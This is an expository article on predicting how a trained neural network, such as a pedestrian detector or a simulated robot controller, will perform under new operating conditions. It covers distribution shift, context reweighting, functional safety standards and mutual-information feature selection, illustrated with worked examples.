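# Predicting how a neural network will perform in a new operating domain from a fixed labelled test set

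## What is to be predicted, and why it takes assumptions

A neural network's score on a test set holds for the conditions in which its developers collected that test set. The score can change a lot when the same network runs at night, in another city or on another robot site. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, ran one unchanged pedestrian detector under a range of driving conditions and found that it detected from 47% to 87% of the pedestrians, depending on the light, the size of the group and whether the people were in the road. They called the task of predicting such figures Network Generalization Prediction. Other researchers, most of whom work with image classifiers or tabular data, study nearly the same task under the name "performance estimation under distribution shift". Both groups want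 an estimate that needs no labels from the new conditions.

### The fixed network and the two domains

The network is already trained and will not be retrained. Its owner has a labelled test set, which contains inputs, such as camera images, and the correct answer for each. Each test example also has context features, which are recorded properties of the situation such as brightness, weather, scene type or the speed of an obstacle. A context is one combination of their values, such as "dark, city street, pedestrian in the road". The testing domain is the mix of conditions in the test set. The operating domain is the mix of conditions in which the network will be used, and it has no labels.

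The engineer may have unlabelled inputs from the operating domain, such as a week of dashcam footage, or may know only how often certain conditions occur there. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical perception network that its developers tested in Palo Alto and will use in Seattle. Weather records give the probability of rain in both cities before anyone has recorded an image in Seattle.

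The prediction is a rate, or a small set of rates, for the operating domain as a whole. In their pedestrian study, O'Brien and colleagues predict recall, the share of the pedestrians present that the detector finds. They chose recall, which ignores false alarms, because missing a real pedestrian is more dangerous than avoiding one who is not there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, predict accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right. For robots, the 2019 work splits the outcome into three probabilities that add up to one: success, task failure (the robot misses its goal but hurts nothing) and harmful failure. A collision counts as harmful even if the robot also reaches its goal. For any of these rates, the prediction error is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed values,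 so a prediction of 80% against an observed 85% is off by 5 percentage points.

Much larger literatures cover the related tasks of training networks to generalize and adapting trained networks to a new domain. These techniques aim to improve performance in the new domain but do not estimate it, as O'Brien and colleagues objected in 2019. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also distinguishes adaptation from estimation. An adapted network needs a performance prediction as much as an unadapted one.

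Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs that look unlike the training data. The share of flagged inputs is no substitute for a failure rate, because a network may handle an unfamiliar truck correctly and miss an ordinary pedestrian.

Predicting failure on a single object is closer to the present task. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Ponn and colleagues, who trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict from a pedestrian's attributes whether a detector would find that pedestrian. One can average such forecasts over many inputs to estimate performance across a domain, and Garg and colleagues list several methods that predict correctness input by input. The two tasks still differ. An average can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are poor, because their errors can cancel. Good individual forecasts also give no estimate for a domain until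 someone knows which inputs it contains.

### Three ways in which a domain can differ

A domain is fully determined by two distributions. The first, *p(x)*, describes how often each input *x* occurs, and the second, *p(y|x)*, describes how likely each label *y* is to be correct for a given input. Either can change without the other, and the literature classifies domain changes by which of them changes.

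Under covariate shift, *p(x)* changes but *p(y|x)* does not. For example, when a detector is moved from a sunny city to a rainy one, wet, dim images become more common, but any given image would have the same correct label in either city. Garg and colleagues also require that every input that occurs in operation was possible in testing.

Under label shift, the class proportions *p(y)* change, while the appearance of each class, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. Suppose a network sorts image crops into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the car moves from a suburb to a busy city centre. Pedestrians become more common, but the crops in each class look as they did before. A blurred upright shape is now more likely to be a person, so *p(y|x)* changes too, but only as a result of the new proportions.

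The input-label relation can also change without such a rule. Suppose a network judges from a camera image whether the car may turn right at a red light. California generally allows the turn after a stop, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it, so the same picture of an empty junction has opposite correct labels in Los Angeles and Manhattan. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a simpler example, in which random corruption alters the labels at deployment while the input distribution stays exactly the same, so accuracy falls but the inputs show no sign of it.

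Most estimators assume that this last possibility does not occur. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged *p(y|x)* as the common assumption of performance estimation methods.

### Two worlds that no method can tell apart

Could a sufficiently clever method do without the assumption? A small example shows why it could not.

A network classifies image crops of the road ahead as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The test set has 1,000 labelled crops. Of these, 900 are well lit, and the network classifies 95% of them correctly. The other 100 are dim, and each shows a vague upright shape. The network classifies all 100 as "pedestrian", and 70 of them do show people. It is therefore correct on 925 crops, an accuracy of 92.5%. The engineer also has 1,000 unlabelled crops from the operating domain, 400 well lit and 600 dim. The dim ones again show vague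 upright shapes, and the network classifies them all as "pedestrian".

In world A, the operating domain differs from the test set only in its lighting. The network is right on 95% of the 400 well-lit crops and 70% of the 600 dim ones, which gives 380 + 420 = 800 correct answers and an accuracy of 80%. In world B, the crops are the same pixel for pixel, but the car is driving along a street lined with bollards, and only 30% of the dim shapes are people. The network then gets 380 + 180 = 560 crops right, an accuracy of 56%.

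Any method can use only the labelled test set, the network and the unlabelled crops, which are the same in both worlds. Brightness readings, confidence scores and embeddings (the vector of numbers that a network computes from an input just before its final prediction) are derived from the crops, so they are the same too. The method must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. Since the true figures are 24 points apart, that answer is wrong by at least 12 points in one of them. A method that predicts 80%, as reweighting the test results by brightness would, is exactly right in world A and 24 points too high in world B. A million more unlabelled crops would not help, because they too would fit both worlds. The gap could also be larger than 24 points. If the labels can be anything, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

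Garg and colleagues prove a general result for an engineer who knows the testing domain perfectly, labels included, and knows exactly how often each input occurs in operation. Even then, the data determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in operation if and only if they determine a unique *p(y|x)* for the operating domain. The "if" direction holds because anyone who knows *p(y|x)* can compute the accuracy. For the other direction, the proof takes two candidates for *p(y|x)* that both fit the data and builds a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first candidate makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes label 1 less likely. This classifier has a strictly higher error under the first candidate than under the second, so the data do not determine its accuracy. In general, then, finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the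 new domain.

No single estimator therefore works for every kind of shift, and even the choice between the two textbook assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, changes the predicted performance. Suppose half the crops in a test set show a pedestrian, and a network answers "pedestrian" whenever it finds an upright shape. It finds one in 90% of the crops with a pedestrian and 20% of those without, or 55% of all test crops. In the operating domain it finds one in only 34% of crops. Under label shift, the share of crops with a pedestrian must have fallen to 20%, so the predicted accuracy is 82% and the recall stays at 90%. Under covariate shift, the predicted accuracy is about 86% and the recall is 79%.

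Garg and colleagues use an example with two bell-shaped classes to show that when the two error estimates differ, the data don't determine which one is right. This conclusion holds even though their claim that the estimates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. A threshold halfway between two classes that are equally common in the test set gives the same error either way.

A broader assumption could cover both cases by allowing label shift and covariate shift in sequence. Tasche (2026) studies this kind of shift in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* and notes that unlabelled operating inputs are no longer enough to identify it without further constraints.

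In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) restate the impossibility for performance estimation, calling the problem "ill-posed" if the operating domain can differ arbitrarily from the testing domain. Their method assumes that some single model would do reasonably well in both domains, which is a looser condition than covariate or label shift. World B violates even this condition, because a rule that calls dim upright shapes people is wrong on 30% of them in the test set and 70% among the bollards, while the opposite rule is wrong on 70% and 30%. They write that in such a case neither their method nor any other form of reweighting can give a reliable estimate.

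Predicting a cautious range instead of a single figure does not remove the need for assumptions either. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) studies methods that return a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the true one at a stated rate. With neither labels from the new domain nor an assumption that ties the unseen labels to something observable, the sets must be essentially uninformative in the worst case to meet that guarantee. A bound on accuracy has the same limitation, as the range of 0 to 100% in the bollard example shows.

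A guarantee therefore requires either assumptions or evidence linked to labels (*After the Federation*, 2026). According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs do not determine how much slack such an assumption has. An engineer can argue for the assumption from knowledge of cameras, streets and weather, but cannot confirm it from these data.

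### Why safety engineers want the number anyway

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with whether a system's safety functions work correctly. Two of its main standards are IEC 61508, for electrical and electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles. O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom work at the safety company exida, start from these standards' techniques for software. Engineers write a specification that ties each required behaviour to a code module. They run white-box tests, with inputs chosen so that every branch of the code runs, and read the code to find human mistakes.

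Each of these is poorly suited to a neural network. No module is responsible for finding pedestrians at dusk; the labelled training examples specify that behaviour only implicitly. The network is a black box, so there are no meaningful branches for a tester to cover. An inspector will not find the cases in which it fails by reading its weights, which may number in the millions.

The standards bodies have since acknowledged the gap and closed part of it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some forbade it. It lists the lack of a prior specification and the limits of test coverage among the problems of verification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024) extends to AI both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from a system's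 performance limits rather than from a fault. It sets no detailed requirements, on the grounds that the range of AI uses and the pace of change made them impossible. Instead, it relies on each project to build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case supported by evidence.

The older standards remain in use beside it. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep networks, and in their comparison ISO 26262 does not cover lack of generalization at all. They treat that limitation as a potentially fatal hazard, since a car that fails to detect objects in unseen conditions may hit them. A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft of part 1, described on BSI's consultation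 page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, extends the standard's scope to a first class of AI software, and to a second class only in combination with a separate technical specification.

An assurance argument needs evidence about how the network will perform where it is used, and a test score from another domain is weak evidence of that. With a predicted failure rate for the operating domain, an engineer can compare it with the required rate before anyone deploys the network, which is the use O'Brien and colleagues have in mind. As the bollard street example shows, the prediction is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, so the argument also has to state and defend that assumption.

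### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what should replace the missing labels from the new domain. Advocates of context reweighting assume that the network's expected failure rate within a context is the same in both domains, and average the measured rates, weighted by how common each context will be in operation. Others estimate performance from the network's own embeddings and confidence. Garg and colleagues, for example, use average thresholded confidence, which predicts accuracy as the share of unlabelled inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold fitted on labelled data. Others recreate the new conditions by editing test images or running simulations, and assume that the imitated conditions cause the same failures as the real ones. Some think it is worth the expense to run a limited number of trials in the new domain and record the outcomes, because these observations replace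 some of the assumptions the other approaches need.

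## Reweighting test results by known context features

A test set with the wrong mix of conditions may still measure performance well in each condition. For example, testing a pedestrian detector on 800 daytime images and 200 night-time images gives rough estimates of its failure rate by day and by night. If the car will drive mostly at night, the overall test score no longer applies, but the two separate failure rates may still hold. Context reweighting estimates the new overall failure rate by averaging these two rates, weighted by the proportions of day and night expected in the new domain.

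### From test results to a prediction

Let *p_O(c)* be the share of operating situations that fall in context *c*, and let *g_O(c)* be the network's expected failure rate in that context in operation. The failure rate of a whole domain is the average of the rates in its parts, weighted by their size:

failure rate in operation = Σ p_O(c) g_O(c)

The sign Σ means a sum over all contexts. This step is only arithmetic and holds for any network and any division into contexts. The difficulty is that nobody can measure *g_O(c)* without labels from the operating domain. The stability assumption sets it equal to *g_T(c)*, the expected failure rate in the same context in the testing domain, which the engineer can estimate by counting:

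g(c) = failed tests in context c ÷ all tests in context c

Putting the measured rate in place of the unknown one gives the prediction:

predicted failure rate = Σ p_O(c) g(c)

O'Brien and colleagues gave the formula in this form in 2021, after using a version with success rates in 2019.

Suppose the detector failed in 80 of the 800 daytime tests (10%) and 80 of the 200 night-time tests (40%), for an overall failure rate of 16% (160 of 1,000). If the operating domain is 30% day and 70% night, the predicted failure rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%, nearly twice the test figure. The network is the same, and the prediction requires no new images.

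The engineer can also use the separate terms to decide how to restrict the car's use. Night driving accounts for 28 of the 31 percentage points. If the specification allows a failure rate of 20%, at most a third of the driving can be at night.

Importance weighting, a general statistical method, gives the same prediction. It weights each test example by how common its kind is in the operating domain relative to the test set. Here the weight is *p_O(c)/p_T(c)*, where *p_T(c)* is the share of the test set in context *c*. In the example, each daytime test gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each night-time test a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The 80 daytime failures then count as 30 and the 80 night-time failures as 280, for a weighted total of 310 failures in 1,000 tests, which is again 31%.

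Weighting the individual failures gives the same result as the formula. If *N_c* of the *N* tests fall in context *c*, then *p_T(c)* is *N_c/N*, and the context contains *N_c g(c)* failures. Multiplying those failures by their weight and dividing by *N* gives *p_O(c) g(c)*, which is the formula's term for that context. The match is exact only if *p_T(c)* is the share counted in the test set, so an engineer who planned for 20% night tests but got 19% should use 19% in the weights.

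*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) traces importance weighting to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and notes that pollsters and epidemiologists routinely correct their estimates in a similar way. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shimodaira (2000) with the covariate shift assumption that most machine learning versions rely on. The survey also describes how to use the same weights to correct for a shift in cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between models on held-out data.

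### The case for using contexts

The formula needs only the frequency of each context in the new domain, which may come from weather records, traffic counts or a planned work schedule. An engineer can therefore compare ten candidate cities before collecting camera data in any of them. The formula doesn't require access to the network's internal workings, and a safety assessor can check every number in it.

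Weighting by everything in the image instead of a few recorded features often works badly. Chen and colleagues give an example with two features, one of which has no effect on the network's performance. This irrelevant feature always lies between 0 and 1 in the test data and between −1 and 0 in the new data. No test example resembles any new one, so every weight is zero and the method predicts a failure rate of zero, whatever the true rate is. A date stamp in the corner of each image could have this effect. Weighting by the relevant feature alone avoids the problem. Even when the two domains overlap, weights computed from many features tend to be extreme, so the result depends on a handful of test examples.

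Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on photographs of faces, which a network had to classify as male or female. They raised the share of blurry photographs from 1% in the labelled set to 30% in the new set. One network classified 97.5% of the sharp images and 91% of the blurry ones correctly, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. Uncorrected estimates for this type of network were off by an average of 1.74 points. Weighting by the single label "blurry" cut the error to 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 for the best method that weighted by general image features. On a set of online comments, the best general method did better, with an error of 0.03 points compared with 0.12 for weighting by eight known identity groups. Both errors were far below the uncorrected 1.62.

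These conditions favoured reweighting, because the researchers created each shift by changing the proportions of known groups. A sharp photograph, for example, was as easy to classify in the new set as in the old one. The results show how well reweighting works when its main assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

A context feature affects the prediction only if it is associated with failure and its frequency differs between the domains. If the detector failed equally often by day and night, a change in the share of night driving would not alter the prediction. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for variables associated with failure. It also distinguishes between weighting the test examples and modelling the expected loss for each kind of case, then averaging the model over the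 new population. The weighting estimators use the data less efficiently, even with correct weights. With a small number of discrete contexts, both methods give the same sum, because the measured rate *g(c)* is itself the model of the loss.

Safety engineers outside machine learning also reweight by context. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, estimate the risk of an automated vehicle this way, with failures weighted by severity. For each traffic scenario, they multiply how often it occurs by how likely a crash is and how severe the injuries would be. They then add up the products over the vehicle's operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for. The frequencies come from data that vehicles upload as they drive, and the crash probabilities come from simulation.

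For emergency braking, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into the frequency of its triggering condition and the probability that the system misbehaves when that condition occurs. Unwanted braking, for instance, follows from a false prediction of a collision. If false predictions are much more common than unwanted braking, engineers can estimate the frequency of false predictions from fewer kilometres of driving. Using this estimate to reduce the driving needed requires a version of the stability assumption, namely that either the datasets behind the two estimates are equivalent or the conditional probability does not depend on the system.

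Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, apply the idea to a single planned action. In their simulation, a learned controller makes one robot arm pick up a box and hand it to another, without knowing exactly how heavy or slippery the box is. They simulate the whole action with the most likely mass and friction and find the moments when the grip or the motors come closest to their limits. They then recompute only those moments for each point on a 48 × 48 grid of masses and frictions. The robot may act only if the average risk score, weighted by the probability of each combination, is below a set tolerance. The probabilities describe uncertainty about one box instead of how common different boxes are, but the calculation is the same.

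### The robot study of 2019

O'Brien and colleagues first tested context reweighting in 2019 on a simulated robot. The robot moves along a straight line between 0 and 50 inches from its base. An obstacle crosses the line from right to left, with its lower edge 25 inches from the base. Three numbers define a run: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its start time (0 to 10 seconds) and the robot's goal position (0 to 50 inches). Each second, a small neural network moves the robot 5 inches forward or back. The robot keeps moving after reaching its goal, and the run lasts 100 seconds unless the robot hits the obstacle.

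The network receives the positions of the robot and the obstacle, the obstacle's speed and the goal, with random noise added to imitate imperfect sensors. It doesn't receive the time. O'Brien and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. Reaching the goal earned 30 points and a collision lost 50, with smaller amounts for individual moves.

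They call the probabilities of success, task failure and harmful failure "Machine Learning Dependability", "Task Undependability" and "Harmful Undependability". The prediction for each outcome is a weighted sum of its rates in each context. The three rates add up to 100% in every context, and all three sums use the same weights, so the predictions also add up to 100%.

The test set consisted of 100,000 runs drawn uniformly from the full range of speeds, start times and goals. The network succeeded in 90.35% of them, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%. All the harmless failures occurred at obstacle speeds of 0.80 inches per second or less. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, and a very slow obstacle left too little time afterwards, although the robot could easily have reached its goal before the obstacle arrived. All the collisions occurred with goals of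 38.47 inches or more, where the network had learned to head for the goal at the wrong moment, even though the penalty for a collision was larger than the reward for success.

To make predictions, O'Brien and colleagues divided each of the three ranges into 10 equal parts and measured the outcome rates in each of the resulting 1,000 cells. They then defined four new operating conditions, in all of which the start time remained uniform.

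| Operating condition | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal position (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 30 |
| 2 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 3 | Bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 4 | Bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Bell curve, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

Condition 1 leaves out all the goals that led to collisions, and condition 2 concentrates on them. Conditions 3 and 4 add slow obstacles, where the harmless failures occurred. The researchers ran another 100,000 simulations under each condition, and all twelve predictions (three outcomes in four conditions) came within 2 percentage points of the observed rates.

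The collision rate across the whole test set was 5.47%, and every collision happened in a run with a goal between 30 and 50 inches. That range contains 40% of the test runs but all the runs in condition 2, so the reweighted prediction for condition 2 is about 5.47% ÷ 0.4 = 13.7%. The observed rate was within 2 points of this prediction, so the unadjusted figure of 5.47% would have been at least 6 points too low.

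### Why the robot was an easy case

The robot study shows that the method works under nearly ideal conditions. Speed, start time and goal describe a run completely apart from sensor noise, which has the same distribution in every condition. Because the test runs and operating runs also come from the same simulator, the network's failure rate for a given speed, start time and goal can't change between the two domains. The researchers also chose the operating conditions, so they knew exactly how often each one occurred.

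They also had plenty of data, with about 100 test runs per cell. In condition 2, for example, the prediction uses about 40,000 test runs, so random variation should shift a collision rate of 13.7% by only about 0.2 points. Few real test sets have this much data. Six features with ten divisions each would produce a million cells, which would need 100 million runs for the same density. A simulator might produce that many, but a team that has to photograph and label street scenes could not. This is why the later pedestrian studies first select a few informative features.

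Conditions 1 and 2 are even easier because their ranges follow the edges of the cells. The goal cells are 5 inches wide, so a range of 0 to 30 or 30 to 50 inches includes or excludes each cell entirely. Within an included cell, the operating runs are spread as evenly as the test runs were, so the cell's average rate from testing is the right one to use.

The bell curves in conditions 3 and 4 break this match, and O'Brien and colleagues report that the predictions were poorer there. Part of the cause is that the researchers set negative obstacle speeds to exactly zero, which affects about 6.7% of the speeds drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Speeds in the test set's lowest cell are spread evenly between 0 and 1 inch per second, but in conditions 3 and 4 the obstacle never moves in over 40% of that cell's runs. Condition 4 has the same problem at the far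 end of the goal range, where about 6.7% of goals land on exactly 50 inches.

To estimate the size of the error roughly, suppose that, for goals beyond 30 inches, every run with an obstacle speed of 0.80 or less is a harmless failure, which fits the published totals. The measured failure rate in the lowest speed cell is then 80%. The bell curve puts 15.9% of runs in this cell, so the method predicts a task failure rate of 12.7%. The true rate is 13.6%, the share of runs with a speed of 0.80 or less, so the prediction is 0.9 points too low. Halving the cell width would reduce the error to about 0.2 points.

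O'Brien and colleagues likewise expected finer cells to help, but finer cells contain fewer test runs. Halving the width in all three dimensions turns 1,000 cells into 8,000 and leaves about 12 runs in each. The method in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) can need many more cells, because it divides the input space finely enough that all the inputs in a cell share one correct label. It then weights each cell's misclassification rate by how often operation will produce such inputs. An example with only two input dimensions takes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and a third dimension at the same resolution would raise that to more than 15 million.

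### A safety function from the same test results

An engineer can also use the test results to prevent some failures, because they show where the failures occur. In functional safety, a safety function is a separate mechanism, such as the relief valve on a pressure vessel, that returns a system to a safe state when a hazard arises. O'Brien and colleagues built one for the robot. All the collisions had occurred with goals of at least 38.47 inches, so they capped the goal that the network receives at 37.97 inches, half an inch lower. To succeed, the robot still had to reach its original goal, which it could do because it keeps moving after reaching the capped one.

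In 100,000 new runs under the testing conditions, the collision rate fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, or about 7 runs. Harmless failures rose slightly, from 4.18% to 4.81%. The success rate rose from 90.35% to 95.19%, which surprised the researchers, who do not expect safety functions in general to make success more likely. With the capped goal, the network waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved as far forward as it could, so most runs that would have ended in a collision succeeded instead.

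The 0.007% collision rate applies to the uniform mix of conditions used in testing. O'Brien's 2022 doctoral thesis, which returns to the robot, notes that the remaining collisions occurred when goal distance and obstacle speed were both at their maximum. A site with mostly distant goals and fast obstacles would therefore have a higher rate. To predict that rate, an engineer would have to measure the rate in each cell again, because the safety function has changed how the robot behaves. Seven collisions are also too few to show much about how the risk varies among the most distant goals and fastest obstacles, but running more simulations under those conditions would be an easy remedy.

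### What the prediction assumes

In 2019 O'Brien and colleagues assumed that the context features describe the situation completely. They acknowledged that this may be realistic on a closed industrial site but not on a street, where countless different images fit the description "a tree in the rain". For pedestrian detection they replaced the assumption with a weaker one, which only requires the average failure rate in each context to be stable. The method in its current form needs the following:

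- Failure rates within contexts are stable (the stability assumption).
- The engineer knows how often each context occurs in operation.
- The test set contains examples of every context that occurs in operation, and they are typical of that context.
- The context features are recorded in the same way in both domains.

The second assumption is that features are independent. O'Brien and colleagues allow an engineer to estimate how often features occur together by multiplying their separate frequencies if this assumption holds, but weather and light often are not independent. For example, if it rains 20% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, multiplying gives 8% for rain in the dark, but the true share is 15% if three quarters of the rain falls after dark.

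The 2019 study required at least one test per cell. This is a minimal requirement, because a single test can only give a failure rate of 0% or 100%. In 2021 the researchers allowed untested contexts but assigned them the maximum loss, which for a pedestrian detector means assuming that it will miss every pedestrian in those contexts.

The fourth assumption is easy to overlook, and it can fail when a feature is recorded differently in the new domain. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tests a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. When the researchers increased the share of less active users, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change. They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half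 of the users. The weighting method treated these users as inactive, although many were as active as before, and its error rose to 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. A new camera with different exposure could distort a brightness feature in the same way, because the feature would no longer class the same streets as "dark".

### Three sources of error

When a prediction turns out wrong, the error has three parts. Let *q(c)* be the engineer's estimate of how often context *c* will occur, and *p_O(c)* its true frequency. As before, *g(c)* is the measured failure rate, *g_T(c)* the expected rate in the testing domain and *g_O(c)* the expected rate in operation. The prediction minus the true failure rate is then the sum of three terms:

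1. Σ p_O(c) [g_T(c) − g_O(c)], the change in failure rates within contexts
2. Σ [q(c) − p_O(c)] g_T(c), the error in the assumed mix of contexts
3. Σ q(c) [g(c) − g_T(c)], the sampling noise in the measured rates

The split is exact, since the intermediate quantities cancel when one adds the terms up.

The first term can be large even if the network responds to each image as it did before. Suppose the 40% night-time failure rate in the earlier example is an average of 30% on dry nights and 70% on wet nights, with a quarter of the test nights wet. If half the nights in the new city are wet, the night-time rate there is 50%. With 70% night driving, the overall failure rate is then 38%, which is 7 points above the predicted 31%. Recording rain as a second context feature would remove this error. The robot's lowest speed cell had a similar problem because the mix of speeds inside it changed.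 In other cases the cause may be something nobody recorded, such as a different camera mounting. Later studies of pedestrian detection across datasets give some evidence of how large this term can be.

The second term depends on how much the failure rates differ between contexts. If night makes up 60% of the driving instead of the assumed 70%, the true failure rate is 28%, and the prediction is 3 points too high. If the day and night rates were equal, the mistake would have no effect. Good frequency data are hard to get for road traffic. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe scenario databases that each cover one region or country, and European projects to connect them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) includes among its open questions how to estimate scenario frequencies and how they drift as new roads open and roadworks come and go.

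Only the third term shrinks as the test set grows. In the example, the standard error (typical random variation) of the 31% prediction is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for the test set's own 16%. The prediction has a larger standard error because it depends mainly on the 200 night-time tests, which account for 98% of its variance. Another 800 daytime tests would hardly reduce the standard error, but 200 more night-time tests would bring it down to about 1.7 points. Confidence intervals can express this uncertainty, but they don't cover the first two terms.

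Chen and colleagues prove a similarly structured bound on the error of their method, with three parts. The first, which corresponds to the first term above, comes from relevant properties that change between the domains but that the user has not modelled. The second comes from mistakes in assigning examples to groups. The third is random variation, which falls with the square root of the number of labelled examples and grows with the largest weight. If the groups capture every relevant change and every example is assigned correctly, the first two parts are zero and the estimate converges to the true value as the number of labelled examples grows.

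The three terms can have different signs and cancel. Suppose night driving makes up 60% of driving in the new city instead of 70%, and the night-time failure rate there is 50% instead of 40%. Suppose also that the engineer, by chance, measured a night-time rate of 43% in the test set. The prediction is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 43% = 33.1%, and the true failure rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%. The prediction is only 0.9 points too low, even though the three terms are −6, +3 and +2.1 points. An accurate overall prediction is therefore weak evidence that the stability assumption holds. Checking the assumption directly requires labels from the operating domain, so that failure rates can be compared within each context.

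## Choosing context features from data: the pedestrian detection studies

The simulated robot needed only three context features, which its designers knew in advance. Nobody has such a list for a street camera. Light, weather, crowding and a pedestrian's position could all affect a detector, but a test set of ordinary size is only large enough to measure the failure rate in a limited number of contexts. In their 2021 pedestrian study, O'Brien and colleagues therefore used the test results to choose a small set of features, which they call the context subspace.

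### Too many contexts to test

O'Brien and colleagues point out that *K* features with *n* values each give *n^K* contexts. They had nine features for each pedestrian. The dataset already recorded the time of day (three values), the weather (six) and the type of scene (three). To these they added the brightness of the whole image, the brightness inside the box around the pedestrian, and a flag for whether the pedestrian was in the road. The last three features were counts of the pedestrians in the image: in the road, outside it and in total.

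They divided each numerical feature with more than ten values into ten equal intervals. The nine features then define up to 10.8 million contexts, but the test set contained only 11,653 pedestrians, so nearly every context would be empty and most of the others would hold a single pedestrian.

### Ranking the features

The ranking uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Let *L* be the outcome for a pedestrian (missed or found) and *C* a context feature. Their mutual information is

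I(L; C) = Σ p(ℓ, c) log [ p(ℓ, c) / (p(ℓ) p(c)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the detector fails equally often at every value of the feature. Take the earlier detector that failed in 10% of 800 daytime tests and 40% of 200 night-time tests. Before anyone knows the lighting, the uncertainty about the outcome is 0.634 bits. Knowing whether it is day or night lowers it to 0.569 bits, so the mutual information is 0.065 bits.

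The algorithm first selects the feature with the highest mutual information with the outcome. Taking the next-highest feature could waste a place, because "time of day" mostly repeats what "brightness" has already revealed. The algorithm therefore gives each remaining feature a score that subtracts its overlap with every feature *S* already selected:

score(C) = I(L; C) − Σ I(C; S)

The search adds the feature with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. It is called greedy because it picks the best next feature and never reconsiders earlier choices.

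The formula is much older than the pedestrian study. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, used nearly the same score to choose inputs for a classifier, but multiplied the overlap by a constant β, usually between 0.5 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues' score is Battiti's with β = 1 and the network's failures in place of the class labels. Battiti wanted a shortcut because measuring the information in several features jointly takes too much data; one efficient method of the time needed millions of samples for more than three or four features. He called the sum of pairwise overlaps a heuristic approximation that users would have to test on each problem.

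### Useful features that the score rejects

The score subtracts all the overlap between two features, even overlap that has nothing to do with failure. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images with one pedestrian each, and most of the dark images are also wet:

| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 240 of 400 missed (60%) | 40 of 100 missed (40%) |
| Light | 30 of 100 missed (30%) | 40 of 400 missed (10%) |

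Rain adds 20 percentage points to the failure rate both by day and by night. Darkness has the higher mutual information with failure (0.147 bits, against 0.119 for rain), so the algorithm selects it first. It then subtracts the 0.278-bit overlap between rain and darkness from rain's score, giving 0.119 − 0.278 = −0.159. An irrelevant feature, such as whether the frame number is even, scores zero and so ranks above rain. If the car will drive only on dry nights, the failure rate predicted from darkness alone is 56%, but the true rate is 40%.

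Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, identify what is missing. The information that a new feature adds to the features already selected is exactly

I(L; C | S) = I(L; C) − I(C; S) + I(C; S | L)

The last term is the overlap between the features among cases with the same outcome. In the example it is 0.185 bits, so rain adds 0.119 − 0.278 + 0.185 = 0.026 bits, while the frame number adds zero. Battiti's score with β = 1 leaves this term out. Brown and colleagues show that this is justified if the features are independent of one another within each outcome and the selected features are also independent once the candidate is known, which is rarely true of weather and light.

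The penalty can also become much too large. A feature can provide at most one bit of information about a two-valued outcome, but two features with ten values each can share up to 3.3 bits. Brown and colleagues also note that the sum of overlaps grows with every selected feature while the relevance term does not, so later rankings depend mainly on how much a feature overlaps with those already selected.

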